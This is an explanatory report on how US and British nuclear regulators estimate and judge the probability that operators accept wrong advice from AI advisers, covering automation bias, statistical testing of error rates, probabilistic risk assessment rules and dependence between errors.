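# Quantified human performance in the regulation of AI-assisted operations: nuclear power, aviation, medical devices and the EU AI Act

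## Human error probabilities and the other ways to judge an operator

Reactor operators, pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians work with automation that monitors a process, raises alarms and, increasingly, recommends what to do next. In most of these jobs the person makes the final decision, so safety depends partly on whether that person catches bad advice. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medical devices, and the legislators behind the EU AI Act, have each had to decide what to require of the person as well as the machine. Some ask for a probability of error, while others ask for a time, a test or only a set of working conditions.

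Suppose an AI adviser recommends an action in every case, 2% of its recommendations are wrong, and the operator accepts 30% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the adviser makes 20 wrong recommendations and the operator accepts 6 of them, so 0.6% of all cases end in a wrong action. The developer can measure the 2% by running the system on cases with known answers. The 30% is harder to measure because it depends on who the operators are, what their display shows and how busy they are, and the regulatory question is who must establish it and how.

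The example is deliberately simplified. It assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then acts correctly, and it leaves out sound advice that the operator wrongly rejects. If operators rejected 1 in 100 sound recommendations, that would cause errors in another 0.98% of cases, more than the wrong advice does.

### Errors divided by opportunities

A human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion when it is required. Where records exist, analysts estimate it by dividing the number of times people made a particular error by the number of times they could have made it. The formula appears in the October 1980 draft of a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They dropped their earlier term, human error rate, because some readers take a rate to be per hour, while an HEP is normally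 per demand.

In the example, the 30% is an HEP, because the task is to reject a wrong recommendation and the operator can fail at it only when the recommendation is wrong. The 0.6% is a share of all cases. A regulator who sees only that figure cannot tell a poor adviser with watchful operators (6% of recommendations wrong, 10% of those accepted) from a good adviser with credulous operators (1% wrong, 60% of those accepted).

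Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collected observed error rates for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. In simulator scenarios classed as anomalous, reactor operators performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks (12%) and in 1 of 92 decisions (1.1%). These figures come from a draft whose data points nobody had independently verified, and other difficulties in the scenarios may have raised the error rates. The NRC released the database report as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) in January and followed it in July with *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

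Several other performance measures are easy to confuse with an HEP. The most common is response time. In an example from the 1980 NRC draft, an operator takes 2.3 seconds to respond to an alarm on one occasion and 3.1 seconds on another. The slower response is an error only if it exceeds the limit that the system can tolerate. Xing and colleagues assign separate probabilities to doing the task wrongly with enough time and to running out of time.

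Workload measures effort, and it can fall while safety gets worse. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on AI in nuclear safety review, describes research in which more cockpit automation improved flight performance and reduced mental workload, but pilots watched their primary instruments less closely.

Accuracy averaged over cases is more misleading, because it can rise while hiding the error of interest. In a randomized study of clinicians across 13 US states, which Stein summarises, help from an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and help from a systematically biased model cut it by 11.3 points. As a rough illustration, if those effects applied to 98 sound recommendations and 2 bad ones, average accuracy would still rise by about 2.6 to 4.1 points. That average would correctly show that the adviser helps overall, but not what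 clinicians do when it is wrong.

Another measure is the accuracy of the AI alone, the 2% in the example. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writing from the Halden research project in Norway, observes that AI engineers may regard 94% correct answers as good, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If the 6% error rate and the one-in-a-million target are both failures per demand, and a checking operator is the only safeguard, that operator could miss no more than one wrong answer in 60,000. Real plants have separate safety systems and do not rely on one person to that extent, but the calculation gives an idea of how reliable a person may need to be when the safeguard is that "a human will review the output".

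### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The result can be an error of commission, where the person follows a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, where the person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

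The adviser example counts only errors of commission. When an adviser overlooks a problem there is no recommendation to accept or reject, so a test built entirely from wrong recommendations will not pick up omissions at all. (Reliability analysts use the same two words more broadly. In the 1980 NRC draft, an error of omission is any failure to perform a task or step, and an error of commission is any task or step that a person performs incorrectly, with or without automation.)

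*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both kinds. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did in a control condition with no decision support. The control condition matters because some people would have missed the errors without any computer, and only the excess is automation bias. The same applies to the 30%. If unaided operators would have chosen the wrong action in 10% of those cases anyway, the adviser accounts for the other 20 percentage points.

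Studies have measured error rates both below and above 30%. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in one quarter of cases. The data that Xing and colleagues collected include a flight simulation of icing under time pressure, in which the failure rate for preventing a stall reached 73.6% when a status display gave inaccurate information. With accurate information, the rate was 7.9% or 20.6%, depending on the display (the draft's text and table disagree about which display goes with which figure).

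So there is no general acceptance rate to look up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. The obvious remedies do not reliably remove it. In the clinician study that Stein summarises, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline when the biased model's output came with explanations, which was not a statistically significant change from the result without them. Experts are less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune. Teams did no better than individuals at noticing what automation had failed to flag. In experiments, personal accountability reduced both kinds of error if people had internalised it, but complying with a procedure did not protect them as well.

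The acceptance rate can also change with the quality of the machine. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users of a highly reliable system stop checking it because they so rarely find anything wrong. Suppose the developer halves the adviser's error rate to 1% and operators come to accept 60% of the remaining errors. The share of cases that end in a wrong action is still 0.6%. These figures are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger, but they show why an acceptance rate measured with one version of an adviser may not hold for the next. Stein's question for regulators is therefore "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

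### Five ways to treat the person

A regulator can ask the applicant directly for a human error probability (HEP), in this case the probability that the operator fails to reject bad advice. The applicant estimates it using human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying human failures that matter to safety and estimating their probabilities. The estimate goes into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that calculates the frequency of accidents from equipment failures and human errors. An NRC report on plant event records lists four sources for such estimates: structured expert judgment, training simulator data, performance modelling and operating experience. The estimate usually comes with a range. Swain and Guttmann write ".01 (.002 to .02)" for a best estimate of 1% with about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the bounds, and they concede that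 other analysts could propose other values.

A regulator can assess a time margin instead of an error probability. The applicant shows that operators need, say, 12 minutes for an action and have 30, and the regulator accepts the extra 18 minutes as allowance for slow or hesitant performance. For the adviser, this would establish that the operator has time to check the recommendation against other evidence, but not that the operator does check it.

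Some regimes let the designer assume that the operator will act correctly, provided that the warning is clear, the response is simple and training covers it. This in effect treats a 30% error probability as zero while those conditions hold. The assumption takes little effort to apply and may be quite reasonable for simple, well-practised responses. It is weakest when the advice is plausible but wrong, because nothing in the situation then prompts the operator to disagree.

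Product regulators often prefer to have the manufacturer observe users and correct the design. If three operators in a trial accept wrong advice because the warning about missing data sits in a corner of the screen, the manufacturer has a reason to move the warning without calculating an error rate. This process produces a better display and a list of remaining problems, but it doesn't establish an error probability.

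The remaining method is to measure the person and the AI together. Clinicians or operators work through the same cases with and without the adviser, and investigators compare the results. This comes closest to measuring the 0.6% directly, but at the adviser's natural error rate, a set of 100 cases contains only 2 wrong recommendations, too few to learn much about the person. Investigators can add more wrong advice, but this may make participants more wary.

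Specialists have not settled whether to analyse the person and the AI together or separately. Bye raises the question and leans towards keeping existing methods. He argues that most modern HRA methods start from the human role, so they can still be used when the technology behind the advice changes. He also wants developers to test the human-AI team in simulated conditions before anyone uses it. Stein's evidence points slightly the other way. Multiplying 2% by 30% is sound only if someone measured the 30% with that adviser or a very similar one. If that condition is met, the two positions lead to much the same practice.

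### What a test can prove

A regulator could instead test operators and require that they make no errors. This works well when the error probability is large. If operators accept 30% of wrong recommendations, the chance that they accept none in 15 independent trials is 0.7 to the power 15, or about 0.5%, so even a test this small will almost certainly expose the problem.

Proving that an error probability is small takes far more. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

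*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3 divided by *n*. The last column below gives the number of ordinary cases in which an adviser with a 2% error rate would be expected to make that many wrong recommendations.

| Trials, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error probability | Ordinary cases needed at 2% wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% | 750 |
| 59 | about 5% | 2,950 |
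| 299 | about 1% | 14,950 |
| about 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 150,000 |

Fifteen clean trials are thus compatible with an operator who accepts nearly one in five wrong recommendations. Good operators can also fail the test. Someone with a true error probability of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% target, has about a 26% chance of at least one slip in 299 trials. Allowing one slip raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to 473. The simulator figure of 1 error in 92 decisions is a rate of about 1.1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5%.

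Such numbers are hard to obtain from high-fidelity simulation because each trial may occupy a full crew. In one international study in the data of Xing and colleagues, two of three water-level readings for a reactor's steam generators had stuck at 16% and 14%, above the 12% at which crews had to start emergency cooling. Seven of ten crews failed to start it when they should have. That result is enough to judge the displays inadequate, but ten crews are too few to narrow the underlying probability of failure beyond a range of about 35% to 93%.

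The formula also assumes independent trials. This is nearly true when fifteen operators each face one wrong recommendation, but not when one operator faces all fifteen, because anyone who catches the first planted mistake will look for the next. Asking people what they would do is no substitute for testing them. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine on a false automated alert but then complied with the alert in the simulator.

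### Law, standard and guidance

Much of what practitioners in these fields call a requirement is not legally binding. Laws bind those they name, as do regulations that agencies make under them and conditions in licences. The front matter of the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, an HRA method from October 2022, states that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders, not in the series of reports to which the method belongs.

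A consensus standard is a document that a committee of manufacturers, users and other experts agrees on and a standards body publishes. Companies do not have to follow it unless a law, licence or contract requires them to. A regulator can also recognise a standard, which gives companies that follow it a ready way to show that their products meet the law.

Guidance describes how an agency expects applicants to meet a requirement, or how its own staff will review their submissions. An applicant may propose another method but has to persuade the reviewers that it works, and many will find it easier to follow the guidance. Research publications have even less authority than guidance. The NRC issued a study of how self-checking, peer-checking and automation affect human reliability as a Research Information Letter, the same series as IDHEAS-DATA. Each letter carries a notice that it is not regulatory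 guidance.

An error probability can affect a regulatory decision even where no rule limits it. NRC staff use PRA, which includes HEPs, when they review risk-informed requests to amend a licence and when they judge how serious an inspection finding is. The word "shall" does not always mean that a requirement is legally binding. In a standard, it binds a company only once the company has to conform to the standard or claims to, and in a proposed regulation it binds nobody until the agency adopts the regulation.

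## Error probabilities in United States nuclear risk assessments

US nuclear regulations set no maximum error probability for a reactor operator. They require some plants to have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers complete only if it includes estimates of human error. Whether anyone must quantify an operator's response to an AI adviser therefore depends first on which part of the regulations governs the plant.

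### Which plants need a PRA

The strongest PRA requirements are in Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, which covers combined licences (for both construction and operation) and the certification of standard reactor designs. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, lists the relevant provisions. A company seeking certification of a design must describe a PRA of that design, and its results, in its final safety analysis report. A company seeking a combined licence must do the same for its own plant.

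The duty continues after the NRC grants the licence. The holder of a combined licence must develop a Level 1 PRA, which estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core, and a Level 2 PRA, which extends the analysis of those accidents to the release of radioactive material. The PRA must cover the initiating events (disturbances such as a pipe break or a fire) and operating modes for which an NRC-endorsed standard exists one year before the scheduled fuel loading. The holder must upgrade the PRA every four years until the plant closes, and extend it to all initiating events and modes by the time it applies to renew the licence.

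Most reactors now operating in the US are licensed under the older Part 50, and the guide lists no general requirement for them to have a PRA. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) states that all nuclear power plants must have PRAs, which describes industry practice more closely than it describes those rules.

Part 50 relies mainly on prescribed accidents and design criteria, and an operator uses a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) when it wants an alternative. Under 10 CFR 50.69, it can sort equipment by safety significance and vary the special treatment each item receives. Under 10 CFR 50.48(c), it can adopt NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard that bases fire protection on risk and performance. Operators also use PRA results to argue for longer repair times or less frequent tests. All of these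 uses are voluntary. If an operator that follows the prescriptive rules installs an AI adviser, the NRC may still ask about its control room, but these provisions do not require it to calculate a human error probability.

Part 53, an optional framework for any reactor technology, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The NRC's *Part 53* overview describes a prominent role for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but the requirement is less strict than under Part 52. In July 2026, the eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* required an applicant to perform a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two.

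Whichever it chooses, the applicant must identify and analyse human errors as well as equipment failures, and must update the analysis at least every five years. The section does not require a probability for each error. An applicant could identify "operator accepts a wrong diagnosis" as a step towards an accident and address it by adding a barrier that works whatever the operator does. For design-basis accidents, the severe but plausible events that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle, the analysis is deterministic. The applicant assumes that only safety-related equipment and the human actions covered by the rule's staffing and human factors provisions are available, so it counts each human action either fully or not at all.

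NRC reviewers can also use these analyses to identify human actions that deserve a closer look, according to the agency's draft guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024).

Regulatory Guide 1.200 applies to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard* records that staff endorsed a separate standard for other designs in March 2022 through a guide issued for trial use. In August 2026 the agency issued a revised guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, also for trial use.

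### What the analyst has to estimate

Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes one way to show that a PRA is good enough for an NRC decision. The 2020 version endorses, with exceptions and clarifications, a PRA standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) issued in 2009. There is a newer edition of the standard, ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), but the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still listed the 2020 guide as the latest when it was updated in August 2025.

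HRA is one of seven technical elements in a Level 1 PRA. Its basic unit is the human failure event, an error included in the model because it starts an accident, disables equipment or omits a response the plant needs. The analyst must identify these events and estimate an HEP for each, accounting for plant conditions, the particular accident and any links between errors.

The guide is brief on how to do this. The NRC's 2005 *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* gives more detail. In a 2006 follow-up, the NRC observed that these practices closely parallel the requirements of an earlier edition of the ASME standard.

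The analyst starts with errors that people make before anything has gone wrong. A technician might close a valve for a test and forget to reopen it, so that a backup pump looks ready but cannot deliver water. The analyst identifies the activities that could cause such hidden failures, screens out those that do not need modelling, defines a failure event for each of the rest and estimates its probability. AI could affect this part of the PRA even at a plant with no AI in the control room. Bye reports that many analysts are discussing whether hidden failures will become more dominant, and suggests that one cause could be engineers using AI in plant design and building in false assumptions.

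For errors after an initiating event, the analyst again identifies the actions that matter, defines the failures and estimates their probabilities. The analyst can then add recovery actions, in which someone restores a failed function or corrects an earlier error. For example, if an operator accepts bad advice from an AI system, a supervisor may notice and reverse the action. That possibility lowers the estimated risk only to the extent that the supervisor has another source of information, because a supervisor who looks at the same AI display may well make the same mistake.

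Wrong advice fits some of these categories awkwardly. The NRC describes the failures after an initiating event as actions that, "if not performed", leave a needed system unable to function. That describes an operator who fails to start a pump because an adviser recommends waiting, but it fits less naturally when an operator follows a recommendation to stop a pump that the plant needs. The NRC's wider definition for systems analysis includes the second case because it covers any human failure that prevents a system from doing its job. The good practices give such errors of commission their own chapter. An analyst who works only from the actions listed in the emergency procedures could miss these errors, because no procedure lists the wrong actions an adviser might recommend.

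#### Rough and detailed estimates

Not every HEP needs a careful study. An analyst can begin with a deliberately high screening value, such as 0.5, and see whether it makes much difference to the plant's risk. If it does not, more detail would add little. Under the good practices, an analysis needs only as much realism as the decision requires, and a conservative estimate may be sufficient. The NRC also warns there against using conservatism as an excuse for not looking into a problem at all. If an analyst assumes that operators accept half of all bad advice and the plant's risk remains low, the result is useful, but leaving the adviser out of the analysis because operators "will always check" is not conservative.

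The standard allows for different levels of effort through capability categories, which grade how detailed and realistic each part of a PRA is. Parts of the same PRA can meet different categories, and a use that depends heavily on operator action needs better HRA than one that hardly involves operators. The good practices don't specify how to meet a particular category, so practitioners have to decide case by case, based on the purpose of the analysis.

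The standard also leaves the choice of method to the analyst. In the good practices, the NRC wrote that the guidance available in 2005 specified what analysts should do but not how to do it, so two analysts could meet the standard and still reach different results. It considered this "particularly true" of HRA because practitioners treated human performance inconsistently.

Neither the guide's list of HRA attributes nor the good practices set a maximum HEP. An HEP of 0.5 can be acceptable if the plant has other ways to stop the accident. Some analysts do set a minimum probability for combinations of human errors, which stops them from claiming that a combination is almost impossible.

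### Several errors from one cause

Combinations matter because core damage usually takes more than one failure. Grobbelaar and colleagues give an example with three human errors whose separate probabilities are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three happen is:

0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Suppose instead that the first error makes the others more likely. With the first error still at 0.01, the example puts the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.06:

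0.01 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

The combined probability is now 30,000 times higher, although the first step is no more likely than before. HRA specialists call this dependence.

An AI adviser is an obvious source of dependence between operator errors. If it misdiagnoses an accident and bases three recommendations on that diagnosis, an operator who has accepted the diagnosis has good reason to accept all three. An analyst who treats them as separate decisions and multiplies three small probabilities will get a result that is far too low. The same dependence can arise across a crew, or across several reactors that run the same software. Bye asks whether there will be common-cause failures "that we don't think about now", and shared AI advice seems a good candidate.

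PRA software can also discard a combination of errors before anyone examines the dependence between them. A PRA model generates huge numbers of failure combinations, and the software keeps the calculation manageable by dropping those below a cut-off frequency, for example one in a trillion per year. Suppose an initiating event that happens once in 100,000 years is followed by the three errors above. If the analyst enters the errors as independent, the combination has a frequency of 1 in 10 trillion per year and the software drops it. With dependence, the frequency is 3 in a billion per year, well above the cut-off.

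Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts first set the HEPs to 1, so that the software keeps every relevant combination, and then put in realistic joint probabilities. In one model with 89 human failure events, this produced about 1.6 million failure combinations containing 1,292 different groupings of human errors. A model with 160 events was too large to solve this way, even just to find the combinations. The analysts had to lower the HEPs to 0.1 and raise the cut-off, and they still found 24,331 groupings.

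No analyst can study 24,331 groupings by hand, so software applies general rules and a person examines the important ones. Grobbelaar and colleagues consider a minimum joint probability necessary for Capability Category I work, in which nobody has analysed dependence in detail, but generally unnecessary for Category II, because the systematic rules already justify the level of dependence. Omitting the minimum is reasonable if the rules cover the link in question. Rules written for crews with conventional displays might cover tasks that the same people perform close together in time, but not two tasks that depend on the same AI diagnosis.

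### An AI adviser in the calculation

SPAR-H, a method that Gertman and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 2005, is one of the simpler ways to produce an HEP. The analyst starts with a base probability for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the interface. For example, the base probability for a diagnosis might be 0.01, with a good interface halving it and a misleading one multiplying it by 50. The analyst's rating of the AI adviser could then change the HEP by a factor of 100, from 0.005 if the adviser is rated as a good interface to 0.5 if it is rated as misleading.

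Both ratings are defensible, because the adviser is helpful when it is right and misleading when it is wrong. A single rating for "the interface" hides this. A better calculation treats the two situations separately and weights them by how often each arises. With the 2% error rate from the earlier example:

0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0149

So the operator would make a wrong diagnosis about 1.5% of the time with the adviser, compared with 1% without it. On these assumptions, the adviser helps only if it is wrong in less than about 1% of cases.

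The table shows how this could affect the plant, assuming an accident that occurs once in 1,000 years and an automatic backup that fails once in 100 demands. In this example, core damage occurs only if the backup fails and the operator also misdiagnoses the accident.

| Treatment of the adviser | HEP for diagnosis | Core damage from this accident |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million per year |
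| Rated as a good interface | 0.005 | 1 in 20 million per year |
| Right in 98% of cases, misleading in 2% | 0.0149 | about 1 in 7 million per year |
| Rated as a misleading interface | 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 per year |

The NRC usually judges risk by core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The latter is the frequency of accidents that release radioactive material before evacuation or other emergency measures can protect people nearby. Regulatory Guide 1.174, on risk-informed changes to a plant's licensing basis, addresses changes in these plant-level frequencies, and the operator's human error probability (HEP) matters through its effect on them.

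The difference between the rows matters more at some plants than at others. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC mentions new designs with a core damage frequency from internal events of less than 1 in a million per year. The frequency in the last row alone would be several times the total for such a plant. An older plant might have a high enough total that the same frequency would be a modest share of it. If the plant had a second, independent backup that failed once in 1,000 demands, even the frequency in the last row would fall to 1 in 200 million per year, and the quality of the operator's diagnosis would hardly matter.

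The PRA also needs the adviser's error rate in this particular accident, but a developer may have measured the 2% across all kinds of plant conditions, most of them routine. The adviser may be wrong much more often in the accident, especially if the accident has damaged the instruments that supply its data. If it is wrong in 20% of such cases, the combined HEP rises to about 10%. This is another form of dependence, between the equipment failure that starts the accident and the software that should help the operator understand it.

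The base probability may also change. Bye asks whether operators will still be able to intervene after long periods of monitoring, and whether their skills will degrade. If their skills do degrade, 0.01 is too low for cases in which the adviser is wrong and the operator has to work out the answer alone.

Stating uncertainty about the interface can also change the result. The NRC asks for core damage frequency as a mean value, which even a small chance of a bad interface can raise substantially. An analyst who is 90% confident that the interface is good, but sees a 10% chance that it is misleading, should use a mean HEP of about 0.055, eleven times the figure for a good interface.

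#### What the newer method adds

The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes the general approach, which NRC staff developed in response to a 2006 memorandum. IDHEAS-ECA is the version for analysing particular events and plant conditions.

For an AI adviser, it is useful that this approach keeps the probability of running out of time (*P*t) apart from that of getting the task wrong (*P*c). If the two kinds of failure are independent, the total HEP is:

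HEP = 1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c)

Suppose that without the adviser an operator has a 2% chance of running out of time and a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis, which gives an HEP of about 3.0%. The adviser cuts the chance of running out of time to 0.2% but raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 1.49%, as calculated above. The HEP still falls to about 1.7%, so the adviser is worth having in this case. It could raise the HEP in an accident that leaves the operator plenty of time, because speed would then bring little benefit.

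The family also comes with a body of human error data, including the simulated flights in icing conditions in which an inaccurate status display raised the failure rate from 7.9% or 20.6% to 73.6%. This roughly four- to ninefold increase is much less than the factor of 50 assumed above, but pilots in that simulation already failed fairly often with accurate information. A failure rate of 7.9% cannot rise by a factor of 50, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The 73.6% failure rate is also higher than the 0.5 that the simple multiplication produced. One flight simulation cannot settle the right value for a reactor control room, but it gives the analyst and the reviewer something more specific to argue about than whether to label an interface "good" or "misleading".

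A small simulator test would narrow the argument further. Suppose ten crews each face one wrong recommendation. If the true probability of accepting it is 0.5, there is only about a 0.1% chance that all ten reject it. If the probability is 0.005, that chance is about 95%. The test could therefore distinguish quite reliably between the two ends of the hundredfold range, which accounts for most of the difference in the plant's risk. It could not establish that the HEP is as low as 0.005, which would take about 600 independent trials without an error.

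### How much weight the NRC gives the number

The NRC justifies using uncertain HEPs mainly on the grounds that it does not rely on them alone. In older guidance for staff who review licence changes, it wrote that "risk analysis will inform, but it will not determine regulatory decisions." Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, staff weigh the PRA together with traditional engineering analysis and can also consider qualitative factors. Since 1995, the Commission's policy has been to use PRA to complement its deterministic rules, as far as the methods and data allow.

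This is a sensible way to use a rough estimate, but the other safeguards help only if they do not depend on the same judgement. A backup pump that starts automatically protects the plant from an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis. If the operator can switch the pump off on the adviser's recommendation, the protection is weaker than it appears.

Peer review is another safeguard. Qualified reviewers check the PRA against the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. When the operator uses the PRA in an application, NRC staff do not need to review it in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. The rating of an AI adviser should be among those key assumptions, but that depends on the analyst, who may have entered "good interface" as one of several hundred similar ratings. A simple precaution would be to run the PRA again with the adviser rated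 as misleading and report both results.

A PRA must also represent the plant as the company runs it. But the holder of a combined licence can go four years between required upgrades, and Part 53 allows up to five years between updates. A supplier might update an AI adviser many times over those years. Under Part 53, the reasons for updating the analysis include modifications, procedure changes and new performance data. A new version of the adviser would seem to be a modification, and a company that treated it as routine software maintenance could be left with an HEP for a system it no longer uses.

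Recent changes may give these estimates more influence. Part 53 omits the single failure criterion, a Part 50 rule that requires designers to assume a component fails, regardless of how likely or important that failure is. The NRC considers risk evaluations, defence in depth and performance monitoring sufficient in its place.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would go further for existing plants. It would let companies propose risk-informed alternatives to many prescriptive acceptance criteria. It would also amend 10 CFR 50.59, which determines when a company can change its plant without prior NRC approval. Companies could then use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no "more than minimal" increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of equipment malfunction. If the NRC adopts this amendment,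 a company could in some cases use an HEP to help justify a change that NRC staff would not review beforehand.

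## Human reliability claims in British nuclear safety cases

In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant must make a written argument, called a safety case, that the plant is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the argument. If the safety case relies on an operator to reject bad advice from an AI system, the company must show that the operator can do so. The company may also have to give a human error probability (HEP), but ONR expects it to analyse the operator's task first.

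### How ONR judges a safety case

The legal duties come mainly from the conditions of the site licence. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, and Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. None of these conditions sets a maximum human error probability (HEP). Health and safety regulations from 1999 also require a risk assessment. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) explains that this assessment must consider human error and people who depart from their procedures and training.

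*Human Reliability Analysis* (NS-TAST-GD-063) is a technical assessment guide that helps inspectors apply ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised January 2020). Issue 6 dates from December 2022, and the guide's next major review is due in December 2027. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a consultation draft of a new edition of the principles.

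Inspectors see a safety case several times as a project develops. For the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed for Britain, ONR assessed human factors from a pre-construction safety report. At this stage ONR accepts that a case may contain many assumptions, which the company must later replace with evidence. For example, it could be reasonable to assume in a design submission that operators will check the adviser's output, but someone should have observed them doing so by the time the plant operates.

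### Which actions need analysis

Under principle EHF.3, the licensee should identify every human action that can affect safety, in all permitted operating modes and in all faults and accidents covered by the safety case. These include actions by operators and maintenance staff, and by engineers, analysts, managers and directors who may never touch the plant. Under EHF.5, the licensee should then analyse the important tasks in proportion to their importance. Under EHF.10, its human reliability analysis (HRA) should cover all human actions and administrative controls necessary for safety.

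ONR sorts human actions into three types, and AI advice could cause errors in any of them. Type A errors happen during maintenance, testing or calibration and leave equipment unable to work when needed. Type B errors start a fault, for example when an operator follows a bad recommendation during normal running. Type C errors happen during the response to a fault. The licensee should classify each action by its importance to safety, much as it classifies pumps and valves.

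An operator action can count as part of a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. An existing plant also needs written procedures and assurance that people follow them. When an AI advises the operator, adequate information is likely to be the hardest of these to provide, because the operator needs evidence other than the AI's own diagnosis.

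### Task evidence before the number

The analyst breaks the task into steps, compares the time it takes with the time available, and looks for errors and deliberate departures from procedure. The analyst then examines the conditions that help or hinder the operator, such as workload and display design, and any links between one failure and another. ONR considers an action "substantiated" when evidence shows that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable.

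Inspectors look for links such as "human-system dependence", in which people rely so heavily on engineered or automated protection that they do not perform their own part reliably enough. This resembles automation bias. A licensee that claims both a reliable automated adviser and a vigilant operator therefore has to consider whether relying on the adviser makes the operator less vigilant, and to look for design changes that would reduce the effect.

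ONR wants evidence from conditions as realistic as practicable. A walk through the plant is better than a tabletop discussion using design drawings, and a novel, complex or important action may need trials in a highly realistic simulation. ONR is wary of choosing a human error probability from operating experience alone, because people may under-report failures. Under-reporting is a particular problem with an AI adviser, because an operator who accepts wrong advice may never learn that it was wrong.

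Whether a safety case needs HEPs depends on the type of facility, its complexity and the level of risk. Licensees that produce them use them in the probabilistic safety analysis (PSA, the British term for a probabilistic risk assessment). HEPs can also help show that the plant meets numerical targets in its design basis analysis, which tests the plant's safety measures against a defined set of faults.

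The human error probability (HEP) should reflect the task analysis, and a second analyst should arrive at a similar figure. A licensee that takes an HEP from a database must justify that the conditions behind it are similar enough to those of the task being assessed. It would struggle to justify using the failure rates from the simulated flights in icing for a reactor operator, although those rates would be a good reason to test what operators do with an inaccurate display.

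ONR leaves the choice of method open, as the US PRA standard does, and asks the licensee to justify it, with special attention to in-house methods and new technology. Much therefore depends on the inspector's judgement, and two inspectors may want different amounts of evidence. Prescribing a method, such as SPAR-H with the same multipliers for everyone, would make HEPs easier to compare and let licensees know in advance what would pass. But a licensee could follow every step correctly and still rate its adviser as a "good interface" without watching anyone use it.

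### Very low and very high probabilities

A human error probability below 1 in 100,000, for one action or for several in the same accident sequence, is not prohibited but should prompt extra scrutiny. The inspector may check whether the licensee could have relied on equipment instead, and whether it has analysed working conditions and dependence across the whole sequence and considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

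Direct testing could rarely support such a claim, because it would take about 300,000 independent trials without an error. The licensee therefore has to argue from several separate barriers, and that argument is only as strong as the evidence that the barriers are separate.

ONR also expects a "human performance limiting value", a minimum for the combined HEP in a sequence. It allows for influences such as general overwork or a poor safety culture, and for unforeseen errors. The guide gives no standard value.

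A floor cannot replace an analysis of dependence. In the earlier example of three linked human errors, a floor of 1 in 100,000 would still have put the combined probability 30 times too low. ONR therefore wants the licensee to work out the direct links between errors before applying the floor.

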